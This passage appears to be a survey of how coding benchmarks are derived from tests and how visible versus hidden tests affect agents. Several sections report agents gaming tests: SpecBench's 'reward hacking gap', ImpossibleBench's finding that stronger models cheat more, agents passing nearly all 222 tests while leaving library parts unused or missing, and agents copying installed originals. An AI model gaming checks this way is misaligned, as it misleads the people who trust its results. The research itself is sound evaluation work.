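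### FeatureBench

Zhou and colleagues object that SWE-Flow uses fail-to-pass tests but no pass-to-pass tests. In step 1 of the text converter example, `tokenize` is missing, so `parse` and `render` can't work either. Programmers rarely have to work on a project in that condition. In step 2, the grade depends only on test B. A model could break working code by changing `tokenize` so that test A fails, and still get full marks as long as test B passes.

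FeatureBench uses pass-to-pass tests both to grade the answer and to decide what to remove. Each task is meant to remove one feature and leave the rest of the program working, as if nobody had written that feature yet. The method works on whole test files, each of which usually covers one feature.

First, a person writes the installation commands for a project, which takes about three minutes. A program does the rest. It runs all the test files and keeps those in which every test passes. It picks one as the fail-to-pass file and up to five others as pass-to-pass files. It then traces the calls in these files, much as SWE-Flow does, and marks every function that the pass-to-pass files use.

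Next, a language model reads the fail-to-pass file and identifies which of the imported functions are being tested and which are just tools the test uses. The removal starts from the tested functions. Experts checked this step on 605 imports, of which 158 were really being tested. The model found 89% of the 158, missing about 17, and 81% of its picks were correct, with about 33 wrong. A wrong pick can lead to the removal of a general tool that many features share. As a safeguard, pass-to-pass files must not test any of the functions that the fail-to-pass file tests. If this rule leaves very few candidates, the program treats this as evidence that the model mistook a shared tool for a feature, and rechecks the choice using how often tests call each function.

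The program then works outward from the tested functions. If a pass-to-pass file uses a function, the program keeps it. Otherwise, the program removes it and examines the functions that the removed function called. The search ends when no functions are left to examine, or when the removed code reaches a limit chosen at random between 3,000 and 5,000 lines.

Finally, the program runs the tests with the feature removed, when all the pass-to-pass tests must pass and the fail-to-pass tests must fail, and again with the code put back, when every test must pass. Zhou and colleagues write that all the fail-to-pass tests must fail in the first run, but the sample configuration in their appendix allows up to 30% of them to pass. Some leniency makes sense because a large test file may contain a few checks that don't depend on the missing feature.

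#### How pass-to-pass tests set the boundary

In the text converter example, let test C be the fail-to-pass test and test B the pass-to-pass test. The search starts at `render`, the function that C tests. B doesn't use `render`, so the program removes it and then checks `parse`, which `render` called. B does use `parse`, so `parse` stays, and so does `tokenize`. The task is to write `render`. Without it, B still passes and C fails, and restoring it makes C pass.

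Other choices of pass-to-pass tests produce different tasks from the same test C:

| Pass-to-pass tests | Functions that stay | Functions to write |
|---|---|---|
| B, or A and B | `tokenize`, `parse` | `render` |
| A only | `tokenize` | `parse`, `render` |
| none | none | all three |

The choice of pass-to-pass tests therefore sets the task's boundary. The program uses test C to find where to start removing code, and tests A and B to determine where to stop.

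The boundary depends partly on chance, because FeatureBench samples the pass-to-pass files at random. Suppose the converter had a fourth function, `summarise`, which also calls `parse`, and a fourth test that covers it. If the sample contained only A, the program would remove `parse` and break `summarise`. The checks wouldn't detect this because they run only the sampled tests. The verification shows that the features in up to five test files still work, but other parts of the project may be broken.

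The rule also makes some tasks impossible. Suppose the builder wants a task about `parse` and uses B as the fail-to-pass test. If C is among the pass-to-pass tests, `parse` has to stay because C uses it. Nothing gets removed, so B still passes and the program rejects the task. FeatureBench therefore tends to select features that no other sampled feature depends on. SWE-Flow can make a task of any function that a test runs, including the low-level ones that everything else needs. Its tasks look more like building a product from the start than adding a feature to a finished one, which is what FeatureBench's tasks resemble.

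#### Filters and yield

The pipeline produced 3,825 working environments from 24 Python projects. To make the benchmark difficult, Zhou and colleagues kept only tasks that required more than 100 lines of code and had at least 10 fail-to-pass test points (individual checks that can pass or fail). The test file also had to be from after May 2022. These conditions left 200 tasks.

These tasks are far larger than SWE-Flow's. For tasks that add a feature to an existing codebase, the reference solution averages 790 lines and 29 functions across about 16 files. In a smaller group of tasks, the model sees none of the project and must write the feature as a standalone package.

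The prompts average about 4,800 words. Each one gives an overview of the feature, then lists the functions that the tests call, with their locations, inputs and outputs. The explanations of these functions come from the project's docstrings, and where one is missing, a language model writes it from the removed code. To check the prompts, a senior engineer revised 30 of them by hand. With the revised prompts, one model solved one more task than before and another solved the same number. This suggests that the automatic prompts were adequate for those models, though a sample of 30 tasks could easily miss a moderate problem.

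### Combining tests into larger tasks

*SWE-Dev*, one of two other datasets that use similar methods, has 14,000 training tasks and 500 test tasks, all based on features that the projects' developers wrote tests for. A language model writes the requirements. Zhou and colleagues say that *SWE-Dev* has no pass-to-pass tests and doesn't check the stripped code, so a solution that damages other features can still pass.

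*SWE-Nexus* (2026), the most recent of these projects, builds large tasks by joining small ones. It traces each test file and empties every function the file runs. It keeps the resulting small task only if the tests passed on the original code and at least one of them now fails. It then combines compatible sets of functions into a single task, counts any shared function once, and runs every test file again with all the functions emptied. In the text converter, the sets for A and B would combine into a task to implement `tokenize` and `parse`, graded by both tests.

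A builder can combine sets that no programmer ever worked on together, so the size of a task no longer depends on how the tests divide the project. Of the benchmark's 600 tasks, 484 are combinations. They come from 105 projects in six programming languages, and AI agents adapt the tracing to each project. In October 2026 the best system resolved 37.8% of them in one attempt, so such tasks are still difficult for current models.

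### R2E writes tests for code that has none

All these methods need a project with good tests, and most code on GitHub doesn't have them. R2E, which Jain describes in the same thesis as R2E-Gym, instead starts from an existing function and has a language model write the tests.

Writing a test normally means working out the right answer in advance, which is hard for complicated code. R2E avoids this by keeping the original function as a reference, so the language model only has to invent inputs. The test runs the model's new function and the original on each input and checks that they return the same result. Jain calls the complete program an equivalence test harness, because it also sets up whatever the function needs, such as files or a database connection.

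One task uses `indexer`, a function from the signal-processing library TorchSig that lists the recordings in a folder. The function needs real files to read, so the generated harness creates a temporary folder, fills it with small signal files, and runs both versions of `indexer` on it. It then compares the lengths of the two lists, and the size and position of the data in each entry, so nobody has to write down the correct list.

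#### From GitHub to 246 tasks

Jain's team collected Python projects created after July 2022, to avoid code that the models of the time had seen in training, and managed to install 429 of them. They found 2,073 candidate functions that had a docstring and called other code in the same project.

A language model needs the surrounding code to write a useful test for a function, but a whole project is too much for a prompt. R2E therefore computes a dependency slice, which contains every function and global variable that the function uses, directly or through other functions. It finds these by analysing the code without running it, since there may be no tests to trace. GPT-4-Turbo then uses the slice to write a test harness.

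To check a harness, R2E puts the original function in both places. The two copies should give the same results, so a failure means that the harness is broken or that the function's results vary between runs. About half of the harnesses passed. For functions that depended on code in other files, 46% passed when the prompt contained the slice, 39% when it contained as much of the surrounding code as would fit in 6,000 tokens, and 32% when it contained only the function. The most common fault, in 40% of the failures, was a wrong value or data type. Problems such as missing files caused another 21%.

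This check can't detect a harness that compares too little. If the `indexer` harness compared only the lengths of the lists, the original function would still pass, but so would a wrong function that returned a list of the right length with the wrong entries. R2E therefore also measures branch coverage, the share of the alternative paths through a function that the tests take. Coverage averages 92% in the final benchmark, with an average of 11.5 tests per task. High coverage ensures that the inputs are varied, but a test can run a line of code without checking what the line did, and Jain calls coverage "a softer check".

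After a manual selection, 246 tasks from 137 projects remained. GPT-4 solved about half of them.

#### The reference program as the specification

In R2E, a program is correct if it behaves like the original function, and the generated tests only sample that behaviour. This partly answers Meyer's objection that a test suite is a collection of instances. The function gives the expected output for every input, so a builder who wants more tests only has to generate more inputs. If the function squares its input, for example, testing it on 6 or 1,000 gives expected outputs that can expose a program that fits only the squares of 0 through 5.

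The drawback is that everything the original function does becomes a requirement, including its bugs and arbitrary choices. For example, if the reference for the initials task returned "LVB" for Beethoven, a solution that returned "LB" would fail, even if the docstring said only "return the initials".

R2E tries to reduce this problem by having a language model rewrite each docstring. The model receives the harness and examples of real inputs and outputs, with instructions to describe their format without revealing the program's logic. Jain's team also read the descriptions and rejected the ambiguous ones. They avoided functions with many peculiar special cases, because a precise docstring for such a function would likely be as long as the code.

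## What changes when the model can see the tests?

A model can use a test by reading it or by running it. Reading `initials("Ada Lovelace") == "AL"` shows that the answer should have no full stops, while running it shows only whether the model's current code passes. A benchmark builder can allow both, either or neither.

SWE-bench doesn't let the model read or run its fail-to-pass tests. MBPP lets the model read the assertions but not run them, and Commit0 lets agents do both. A benchmark builder can also let an agent run tests without reading their code, so that it sees only each test's name and whether it passed. Or the builder can show some tests and hold back the rest for grading. If the task is to write a function that returns a person's initials, the test on "Ada Lovelace" might be visible and one on "Grace Hopper" held back, which would catch a function that always returns "AL".

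Showing a test makes its demands fairer, but it also gives the model a second target, which it can hit while missing the request.

### Tests as the whole prompt

*Tests as Prompt* (Cui, 2025) replaces the written request with tests. Its benchmark, WebApp1K, has 1,000 tasks, each to write a small web app. The prompt is a one-line instruction to write code that passes two tests, followed by the tests, which are also used to grade the answer. The apps use React, a JavaScript framework, and a typical solution has about 40 lines.

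The tasks cover 20 kinds of application, such as blogging and pet care. For each task, GPT-4o turned a one-sentence scenario into two tests, one where the user's action succeeds and one where it fails. In a blogging task, the first test types "Great post!" into a box marked "Add a comment" and clicks Submit. It then checks that the app contacted the server exactly once and that the page shows "Comment added successfully". In the second test, a simulated server returns an error, and the page must show "Failed to add comment".

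Cui tested 19 models. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 95.2% of the tasks in one attempt, GPT-4o solved 88.5%, and the weakest model, Llama 3 8B, solved 6.8%. Even the weak models rarely made syntax errors, which appeared in only 172 of 160,000 solutions. Of the error logs from failed solutions, 93% contained either a single error or two errors of the same type.

#### Editing the tests to fit the code

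To find out whether the failed programs were otherwise sound, Cui changed the tests to suit them. The experiment covered seven of the weaker models and three common kinds of error: text or labels on the page that didn't match what the test expected, code that used functions from an older version of React, and code that relied on a module (a package of ready-made code) that the test environment didn't have. For example, Cui changed the expected text or went back to the older version of React. Each change affected only one statement and kept the structure of the test the same.

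| Model | Original tests | Edited tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 33.2% | 64.0% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 30.7% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.2% | 88.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.1% | 75.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 12.7% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.3% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.8% | 65.0% |

Cui reports that Llama 3.1 405B's score rose from 0.302 to 0.885. The higher score equals GPT-4o's on the original tests, but the two aren't comparable because Cui fitted the edits to the answers of the models in the experiment. GPT-4o would presumably have gained from the same treatment.

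Cui concludes that the models differ mainly in how well they follow instructions, and much less in how well they program. This is convincing for the mismatched text, because the expected words were in the prompt. A model that displayed "Comment posted" had missed a stated requirement, even if a user would hardly care. The conclusion is less convincing for the React version, which the prompt didn't mention. Cui classifies those errors as violations of an unspecified preference. The missing modules are an intermediate case, since a careful reader could infer some of the available modules from the test code. The published scores combine all three kinds of edit, so they don't separate the rise due to instructions the models ignored from the rise due to details they had no way to know.

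Some of the visible requirements were also strange. One test submits a customer-support ticket without a title and passes only if the app returns the message "Title is required" and contacts the server exactly once. Programmers usually have the page check for a missing title before it contacts the server, because this is faster, but that design fails the test. Only the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1 solved this task. R1 wrote in its reasoning, "That's not a good practice, but perhaps that's what the tests require." If the test had been hidden, it would have unfairly penalized the better design. Since the models could see it, the failures were fair, but they mostly measured whether a model would abandon a sensible habit to pass the test.

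A harder version of the benchmark gives more evidence that small details of test code matter. Cui joined pairs of tasks so that one app had to provide two features and pass four tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 75%, close to the 78% expected if it handled each feature as reliably as before (0.881²). o1-preview scored only 65.2%, although the same calculation gives 91%. It had solved some of these tasks separately but overlooked a requirement when they were combined. The longer prompt therefore seems to have hurt some models much more than others.

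Cui then tried a variant in which the tests imported the app under two different names, one for each feature. JavaScript lets a file import another file's main component under any name, so both names referred to the same component and the task hadn't changed. But most models tried to write two components. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell to 32%, GPT-4o's fell from 53.1% to 2.6%, and o1-preview solved nothing. A benchmark that uses tests as prompts therefore partly measures how well models read test code, including its quirks.

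These results are old. In *WebApp1K*, the first report on the benchmark, Cui (2024) already considered it saturated for the best models, and the 2025 results stop at models such as o1 and DeepSeek R1. Scores on other small web tasks give a rough idea of how current models perform. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in 58 of 63 runs (92%) on tasks built with Ruby on Rails, another web framework. According to Ruby on Rails (2026), the 21 tasks include bug fixes, security work and small features, and each describes a problem without naming the part of Rails that solves it. The tasks differ too much from WebApp1K's for a direct comparison, but current models clearly don't need a test as a prompt to do well on small web development tasks.

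### Giving an agent the hidden tests

Visible tests can also accompany an ordinary request. Han, Maddikayala and colleagues (2025), in *TDFlow*, gave their system both the issue and the human-written tests that SWE-bench normally hides. TDFlow divides the work among several agents:

1. One agent reads the issue, the failing tests and their error messages, explores the project and proposes a patch.
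2. The system applies the patch and runs all the tests. If the patch doesn't fit the code, another agent repairs it.
3. For each test that still fails, a separate agent runs the code in a debugger and reports on the cause.
4. The first agent reads these reports and proposes a new patch, starting again from the original code.

The cycle repeats up to ten times. If no patch passes every test, TDFlow submits the one that passes the most new tests without breaking old ones.

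With GPT-5 doing this work, TDFlow resolved 94.3% of the tasks it attempted in SWE-bench Verified. It couldn't run 45 of the 500 tasks, mostly because it needs to run and debug each test separately. It therefore resolved about 429 of 455 tasks, or 85.8% of the full benchmark if the missing tasks count as failures. Three programmers reviewed the results for patches that passed the tests without solving the underlying problem. They found three in Verified and four in the smaller SWE-bench Lite, and Han and colleagues counted all seven as failures.

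TDFlow resolved 68.0% of tasks when it had only the issue and had to write its own tests. This probably understates what systems of the time could do without the tests. OpenAI had reported 74.9% for GPT-5 at its release in August 2025, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that other systems did better than theirs from the issue alone. They attribute this to TDFlow's rigid design, which doesn't let it correct a bad test after writing it. The advantage of seeing the tests was therefore probably nearer 20 percentage points than 26, and smaller still if the 45 missing tasks were unusually hard.

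#### Is writing tests the hard part?

Han and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to automatic bug fixing is writing tests that reproduce the bug, and that models can already solve such tests at a human level. Their best evidence comes from runs where TDFlow wrote its own tests. They counted a generated test as valid if it failed on the old code and passed once they applied the reference solution. TDFlow resolved 93.3% of the tasks where every generated test was valid, almost the same rate as with human-written tests.

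The 93.3% covers only the tasks where the model wrote valid tests, and these were not a random sample. A model is more likely to write valid tests when the issue is clear and the bug is simple, and such bugs are also easier to fix. The 93.3% therefore doesn't show that TDFlow would have fixed the remaining bugs if someone had given it good tests. The result with human-written tests is better evidence, because it covers nearly all the tasks.

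Even there, some tests went beyond describing the bug and supplied details missing from the issue, like the exact warning text in the scikit-learn task. TDFlow could also use the tests to decide when to stop, trying several patches and keeping one that passed. Codex's score on HumanEval rose in a similar way when Chen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts passed. An agent given only the issue has to decide without those tests when the work is finished. Because TDFlow worked from the same tests used to grade it, the score can't be used to identify patches that fit only those tests, beyond the few the reviewers caught. Han and colleagues compared TDFlow only with other software, so their term "human-level" describes a high score, not a measured comparison with programmers.

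Access to the tests alone was also not enough. Han and colleagues gave the tests for the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite to four rival systems, all using GPT-4.1. TDFlow resolved 88.8%, Agentless 61.0%, and SWE-agent, ExpeRepair and OpenHands between 47% and 49%. The comparison is rough, since the systems received the tests in different forms and the researchers excluded tasks that failed to run, including about 30% of OpenHands's tasks. Still, the differences are large enough to suggest that using a failing test well is a separate skill. On SWE-bench Verified, removing TDFlow's debugging agents lowered its score from 94.3% to 87.2%.

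Claude Mythos 5 has since reached a similar score on Verified without the tests, perhaps helped by contamination. *TestPrism* (2026) examined whether coding agents could write tests that accept valid programs and reject invalid ones. After trying 14 configurations on 300 tasks, it concluded that reliable test generation "remains far from solved".

*Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) shows that agents can usually write tests that run, but that these tests often check too little. On the shortest requirements, 82.8% of the generated tests passed, but only 45.8% detected every fault that the original human test detected. On the longest, the figures were 70.8% and 22.7%. These results support part of Han and colleagues' conclusion, because an agent that relies on its own weak tests will stop too early.

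### Visible and held-out scores

Visible tests can be weak too, and a perfect score on them may then be weak evidence that the program works. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such scores can mislead. Its 30 tasks ask an agent to build a large program, such as a database or a compiler. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a data format parser to about 110,000 lines for an operating system kernel.

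Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent can use the visible tests as often as it likes, and each one checks a single feature. The held-out tests check combinations of those features. In the database task, the visible tests check separately that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter groups, while a held-out test might need all three in one query. The specification states that people will use the features together, and the reference solution passes both sets. For each program, the researchers computed

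$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

where each *s* is the share of tests passed. One database passed all the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, so its gap was 65 percentage points.

Almost every agent came close to a perfect visible score, but the held-out scores varied widely. Zhao and colleagues report in their summary that the gap between the two scores grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. Their detailed analysis gives 27 points, and that figure is for the 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed. The average gap grew too. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Size predicts the gap only loosely (R² = 0.21), partly because some large programs divide neatly into independent pieces and some small ones don't.

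Zhao and colleagues call this difference the "reward hacking gap". Reward hacking usually means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to encourage. The name is too strong for much of what they found. When they inspected programs by hand, they rarely found deliberate exploits. Far more often, an agent had built features that worked separately but not together, or had missed unusual cases. Combining features is harder than building them one at a time, so an agent that tried honestly and fell short would also have a gap. The gap is best understood as how much the visible score overstates the program's quality, whatever the cause.

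The experiment also doesn't establish that showing the tests made the programs worse. Every agent had visible tests, so nobody knows how the same agents would have done on the held-out tests if given only the specification, and they might have done even worse.

There is better evidence that choosing between programs by their visible scores can favor a worse program. In one compiler run, an early version passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A later version passed 97% of the visible tests but 0% of the held-out ones. The search program managing the run kept the later version because it compared only visible scores.

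Stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench, although none eliminated them. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) used tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, and found that stronger models generally cheated more. These results are compatible because a stronger model is better at building a program whose parts fit together, which closes most of the gap in SpecBench but doesn't help when an honest solution can't pass. The agents in SpecBench used models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex, and newer models would probably have smaller gaps on the same tasks.

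### Passing the tests without delivering the library

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), a study from Microsoft, includes the comparison that SpecBench lacks, because some of its agents worked without any tests. The agents were given a working data table written in React, a web component that lets users sort rows and resize columns. They had to rebuild it in Angular, another web framework, as a library that other programmers could reuse. The original table served as the specification, so the required behaviour was clear.

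The researchers checked that behaviour with 222 tests. A library can't display anything by itself, so the tests operate a small demonstration app that is supposed to use the library. The experiment had three conditions:

- **No access.** The agent compared its work with the original table and stopped when it thought it had finished.
- **Cautious access.** The agent could run the tests and see which ones passed, by name, but could not read their code. The instructions called the tests "a development aid, not as the goal".
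- **Looser access.** The agent had the same tests, but the instructions left out that warning and some other guidance.

The instructions asked for reusable parts in every condition. Two agents, GitHub Copilot with Claude Opus 4.7 and GitHub Copilot with GPT-5.5, each attempted the task three times per condition, for 18 runs in total.

The researchers also inspected four parts of each library (row selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation) to see whether each part existed and whether the demonstration app used it. They checked their judgements by disabling library code and rerunning the tests. In one run that had passed all 29 resizing tests, disabling the library's resizing code made 12 of them fail, so the app depended on it. In another run with the same score, all 29 still passed, so the app didn't need the library's resizing code to pass them.

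| Access to the tests | Claude Opus 4.7, tests passed | GPT-5.5, tests passed | Runs with library parts unused or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 177, 165, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 6 |
| Cautious | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 6 |
| Looser | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 221, 221 | 5 of 6 |

Without access to the tests, the agents delivered real but unfinished libraries, which passed 76% of the tests on average. With access, every agent that ran the tests passed at least 221 of the 222. One run had access but never used it, and it passed 161. Seven of the 12 runs with access had at least one library part that was unused or missing, which the test scores did not reflect. The researchers inspected 48 parts across these runs and found that 12 were present but unused and eight were missing. One run delivered no library.

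The results don't support hiding tests in every case. Under the cautious instructions, all three Claude runs passed every test with a library that the app actually used, a much better result than Claude achieved without the tests. GPT-5.5 left parts of the library unused in both of the cautious runs where it used the tests. Claude's problems appeared only under the looser instructions, which suggests that wording matters. However, the two sets of instructions differed in several ways, and each agent had only three runs under each set. Ma and colleagues leave open how common the problem is with other agents and tasks.

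Access to the tests changed how the agents worked, even when they still produced a library. In the three runs without access, Claude wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own and included the file needed to publish the library. In its six runs with access, it did neither. Claude's own tests had missed many faults, so they were a poor substitute for the 222 tests, but they would have helped whoever maintained the library next.

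The problem was easier to miss because agents with access to the tests usually built the demonstration app themselves. Agents without access built none, so the researchers wrote a thin app around each library, and a part missing from the library would have caused failures. If a benchmark always supplied its own app, agents would gain much less by leaving the library out. The 222 tests checked how the table behaved, but the request also covered where the code should be, and running the agent's own app couldn't check that.

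### Choosing which tests to show

Showing a model the pass-to-pass tests is easy to justify, since programmers who change a project normally have its existing tests. Even these tests give the model some help with the new work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents a series of requests on the same project and compared runs in which they could see the tests from earlier requests with runs in which they couldn't. The tests for the current request stayed hidden throughout. Seeing the older tests raised the scores of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 by 4 to 5 percentage points. The paper attributes the gain to agents being able to check that they hadn't broken anything, and to the tests revealing names and conventions that the next request relied on.

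The trade-off is harder for fail-to-pass tests, because hiding them all can cause unfair failures and showing them all can leave errors undetected. Splitting them is a reasonable compromise. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) builds AI agents from descriptions of how they should behave, and makes 40–70% of its tests visible. For each decision the agent must make, the main test is visible and variations on it are hidden, which might reword a customer's message or use an order worth exactly the maximum refund.

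Hidden variations catch errors even in programs much smaller than SpecBench's. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), models could see some of the tests that checked whether their code worked and was secure. Between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed all the visible tests failed hidden ones. Giving models more chances to revise didn't necessarily help. In one group, all 55 programs passed the visible tests on the first try, which left no failures for the model to fix, but five of the programs failed the hidden tests.

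Showing the model more tests doesn't reliably narrow the gap either. Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, some of them about as difficult as the held-out ones. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it grew by 25 points on the compiler task and hardly changed on several others. They suggest that extra tests help when an agent could already build the correct program but had no signal to do so, and don't help when the task is too hard for the agent.

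A held-out test also stops being independent once it influences the work. When TDAD runs as a benchmark, the hidden tests stay hidden for the whole trial, but when developers use it to build a real product, any hidden test that fails becomes visible so that the system can fix the fault. This improves the product, but the developers then need new hidden tests to measure it.

It makes sense for a benchmark to show the model the tests that settle arbitrary choices, such as function names and the exact wording of messages, and to hide tests that apply the same rules to new inputs. The hidden tests must not introduce new rules, such as what to do with the "van" in "Ludwig van Beethoven".

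## Are tests a better starting point for tasks than issues?

Starting from tests makes it much easier to produce many large tasks. It helps less with making those tasks clear, and it removes the work of diagnosing what went wrong. Zhang and colleagues name three advantages of their method: a computer can verify every task, any project with unit tests can supply tasks, and benchmark builders can adjust the difficulty. Issue-based benchmarks also grade with tests, so only the last two advantages distinguish the two kinds of benchmark. Zhou and colleagues add that tests can yield tasks about whole features and a continuing supply of new tasks.

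### Precise tests and imprecise descriptions

An assertion specifies exactly what should happen for the inputs it tests, whereas an issue can leave the fix entirely open, as the scikit-learn request about the `copy` option did. But many test-derived benchmarks don't show the model the assertions. FeatureBench and *SWE-Nexus* hide the grading tests and give the model a description written wholly or partly by a language model, so the tests' precision helps the model only as far as the description preserves it.

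Zhou and colleagues write that their prompts guarantee that a correct solution will pass, because each prompt gives the names, import paths and behaviour that the tests expect. Their experiments on FeatureBench's Lite set of 30 randomly chosen tasks cast some doubt on this. The senior engineer's revisions to the prompts had changed little, but both models solved far more tasks when they also had the tests.

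| What the agent received | Gemini 3 Pro, resolved | GPT-5.1-Codex, resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Description without function names, inputs and outputs | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| Full description | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Full description and the tests | 60.0% | 63.3% |

With the tests, GPT-5.1-Codex solved 19 of the 30 tasks, compared with 6 without them. As with TDFlow, the gain could come from feedback from the tests, from details that the tests supply and the description lacks, or from code fitted to the tests. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but a prompt of several thousand words was clearly a poor substitute for the tests.

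A description can also give too much away. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), which collects tasks in many programming languages, had a language model write descriptions for 509 pull requests from SWE-bench Pro, using the text of each pull request and the code it changed. A second model compared these descriptions with SWE-bench Pro's own and found that 23.0% of the new ones contained extra implementation details and 2.4% contained an outright solution. Test-derived benchmarks also run this risk when a language model writes descriptions from the original code, as in *SWE-Nexus* and, where docstrings are missing, in FeatureBench.

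### How many tasks a project can supply

Few pull requests meet all the conditions for an issue-based task. SWE-rebench V2 began with about 8.6 million pull requests that included tests, and 41,349 of them, roughly one in 200, became working tasks with a fail-to-pass test. These tasks came from 4,006 projects, about ten per project, while SWE-Flow produced about 240 tasks per usable project and FeatureBench about 160.

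Zhang and colleagues say their method works on any codebase with unit tests and avoids excessive filtering, but only about half of the projects they tried qualified. Even when all of a project's tests pass, they may cover only part of what it does. *SWE-Nexus* lists among its limitations that the tasks may underrepresent behaviour and unusual cases that the tests don't exercise.

Issue-based benchmarks need tests too, but they can cover behaviour that the older tests missed. When a user reports a bug, the project's existing tests have usually failed to catch it, and the contributor writes a new one that does. Test-derived tasks cover what programmers had already thought to check, so producing more of them from the same tests won't cover the behaviour those tests missed.

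Tasks from the same project are also far from independent, because they share code and conventions. In *SWE-Nexus*, several tasks may also share a test file. A model that handles pandas well could score well on hundreds of pandas tasks, but this would be little evidence of how it handles other software. Ten tasks from each of 4,000 projects probably test a model's ability more broadly than 160 from each of 24.

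### Whole features

A programmer may build a feature over months and many pull requests, which the project's history does not necessarily link. A benchmark that makes one task from each pull request will contain only pieces of the feature. Tests can avoid this problem because they exercise the finished feature, regardless of the order in which its parts were added. One *SWE-Nexus* task comes from Kompendium, a Kotlin library that generates documentation for web services. It combines seven test files and requires 94 functions, although no single file exercises more than 40. The parts belong together, since 36 of the functions are each used by more than one test file.

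Zhou and colleagues say that only about 18–22% of the tasks in SWE-bench are feature requests, but the share varies a good deal between versions. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, used a language model to classify the tasks and found that feature requests made up 13.6% of SWE-bench Verified and 43.2% of the public part of SWE-bench Pro. The complaint that there are too few feature requests is therefore much fairer about Verified. Raykar, in *What are popular AI coding benchmarks actually measuring?*, reports that the median solution in Verified is four lines of code, and cites an Amazon finding that more than three-quarters of the solutions touch a single function.

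A project's history can also supply larger features if the benchmark builder looks beyond single pull requests. *FeatureArc* (2026) recovers successive stages of one feature from that history and has an agent extend its own earlier code at each stage. The agent therefore has to work with its earlier design decisions, which a single large task doesn't require.

Rewriting a removed feature is also not quite the same as adding a new one, because the surrounding code was developed with the feature in place. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining code gives the agent clues about how the feature fits in. GPT-5.1-Codex resolved 13.9% of the tasks with the surrounding code and 5.9% of those without it, although the second group is small. Programmers also often have to restructure existing code before adding a new feature, which test-derived tasks rarely require.

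### Adjustable difficulty

Benchmark builders can make a given task harder if they derive it from tests, whereas with issues they can only select hard tasks from the past, as Deng and colleagues did by requiring solutions of at least 10 lines. *SWE-Nexus* sorts its test-derived tasks into three levels by the number of test files and the size of the reference solution. An easy task has at most three test files and at most 300 changed lines, while a hard one has at least seven test files or at least 1,000 changed lines. The table gives averages for 12 models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, with one attempt per task.

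| Level | Tasks | Resolved | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 138 | 55.2% | 69.3% |
| Medium | 231 | 20.4% | 50.0% |
| Hard | 231 | 7.4% | 28.1% |

The partial score gives credit for each passing test, weighted by how much of the removed code that test covers. For example, if three tests exercise a 30-line function, each one that passes adds 10 lines of credit.

A longer task may just be several ordinary tasks combined. In 229 of the 484 combined tasks, the test files fall into groups that have no traced function in common, so an agent could treat the groups as separate jobs. A model with a 60% chance on each of three unrelated jobs has only a 22% chance of completing all three (0.6³), even though none of the jobs is harder. Combining separate jobs can't fully explain the falling scores, because the average partial score would then stay roughly level, and it dropped from 69.3% to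 28.1%. Either the parts of the larger tasks were harder or the agents ran out of time. Every attempt had the same limits of 200 turns and 110 minutes, regardless of task size.

### New tasks from old code

A benchmark becomes less useful as its tasks and solutions enter training data. Every issue in SWE-bench Verified dates from 2023 or earlier, and Raykar thinks models have almost certainly trained on them. A pipeline that makes tasks automatically can keep replacing old ones, which Zhou and colleagues present as a way to test models on tasks newer than their training data.

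But even when a task is new, its reference solution is code that the builder removed from a public project, and a model may have trained on that code years earlier. Samway and colleagues suspected that this affected Commit0, and it probably did. If the builder combines the code in a new way, a model can't have memorized the whole task, but it may still have memorized every function, which would also help it pass tests that require arbitrary details. Only code written after a model's training data ends gives real protection, and builders of issue-based benchmarks can get it too by collecting recent issues.

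FeatureBench's tasks come from test files added between May 2022 and September 2025. Zhou and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5's share of passed tests depended little on a task's date and much more on how many lines of code the task needed. This is mildly reassuring about training contamination, but scores would also vary little by date if the model had been trained on most of the code from every period.

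An agent that doesn't remember the code can sometimes get it by installing the published library, which contains the original. FeatureBench's instructions forbid this, and a program searches the agent's logs for commands that read installed packages. *SWE-Nexus* deletes the project's version history before the agent starts.

### What issues offer

An issue records what somebody wanted before anyone had chosen a solution. The description of a test-derived task usually draws on the finished code, so it contains most of the design decisions. Raykar argues that the most valuable parts of software engineering include working out a good specification with the people who want the product and turning it into interfaces. FeatureBench gives the model both the specification and the interfaces. SWE-bench Pro's added requirements also supply some of this information, so the advantage of leaving this work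 to the model belongs mainly to issues in their original form.

Issues also test whether an agent can diagnose a problem. *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps: reproduce the bug, find the faulty code, gather the related code, write a fix and check it. In FeatureBench, the prompt lists where the missing functions belong, so the agent doesn't have to search for faulty code. It still has to understand the project, but it starts with far more information than a programmer who knows only that a page crashes.

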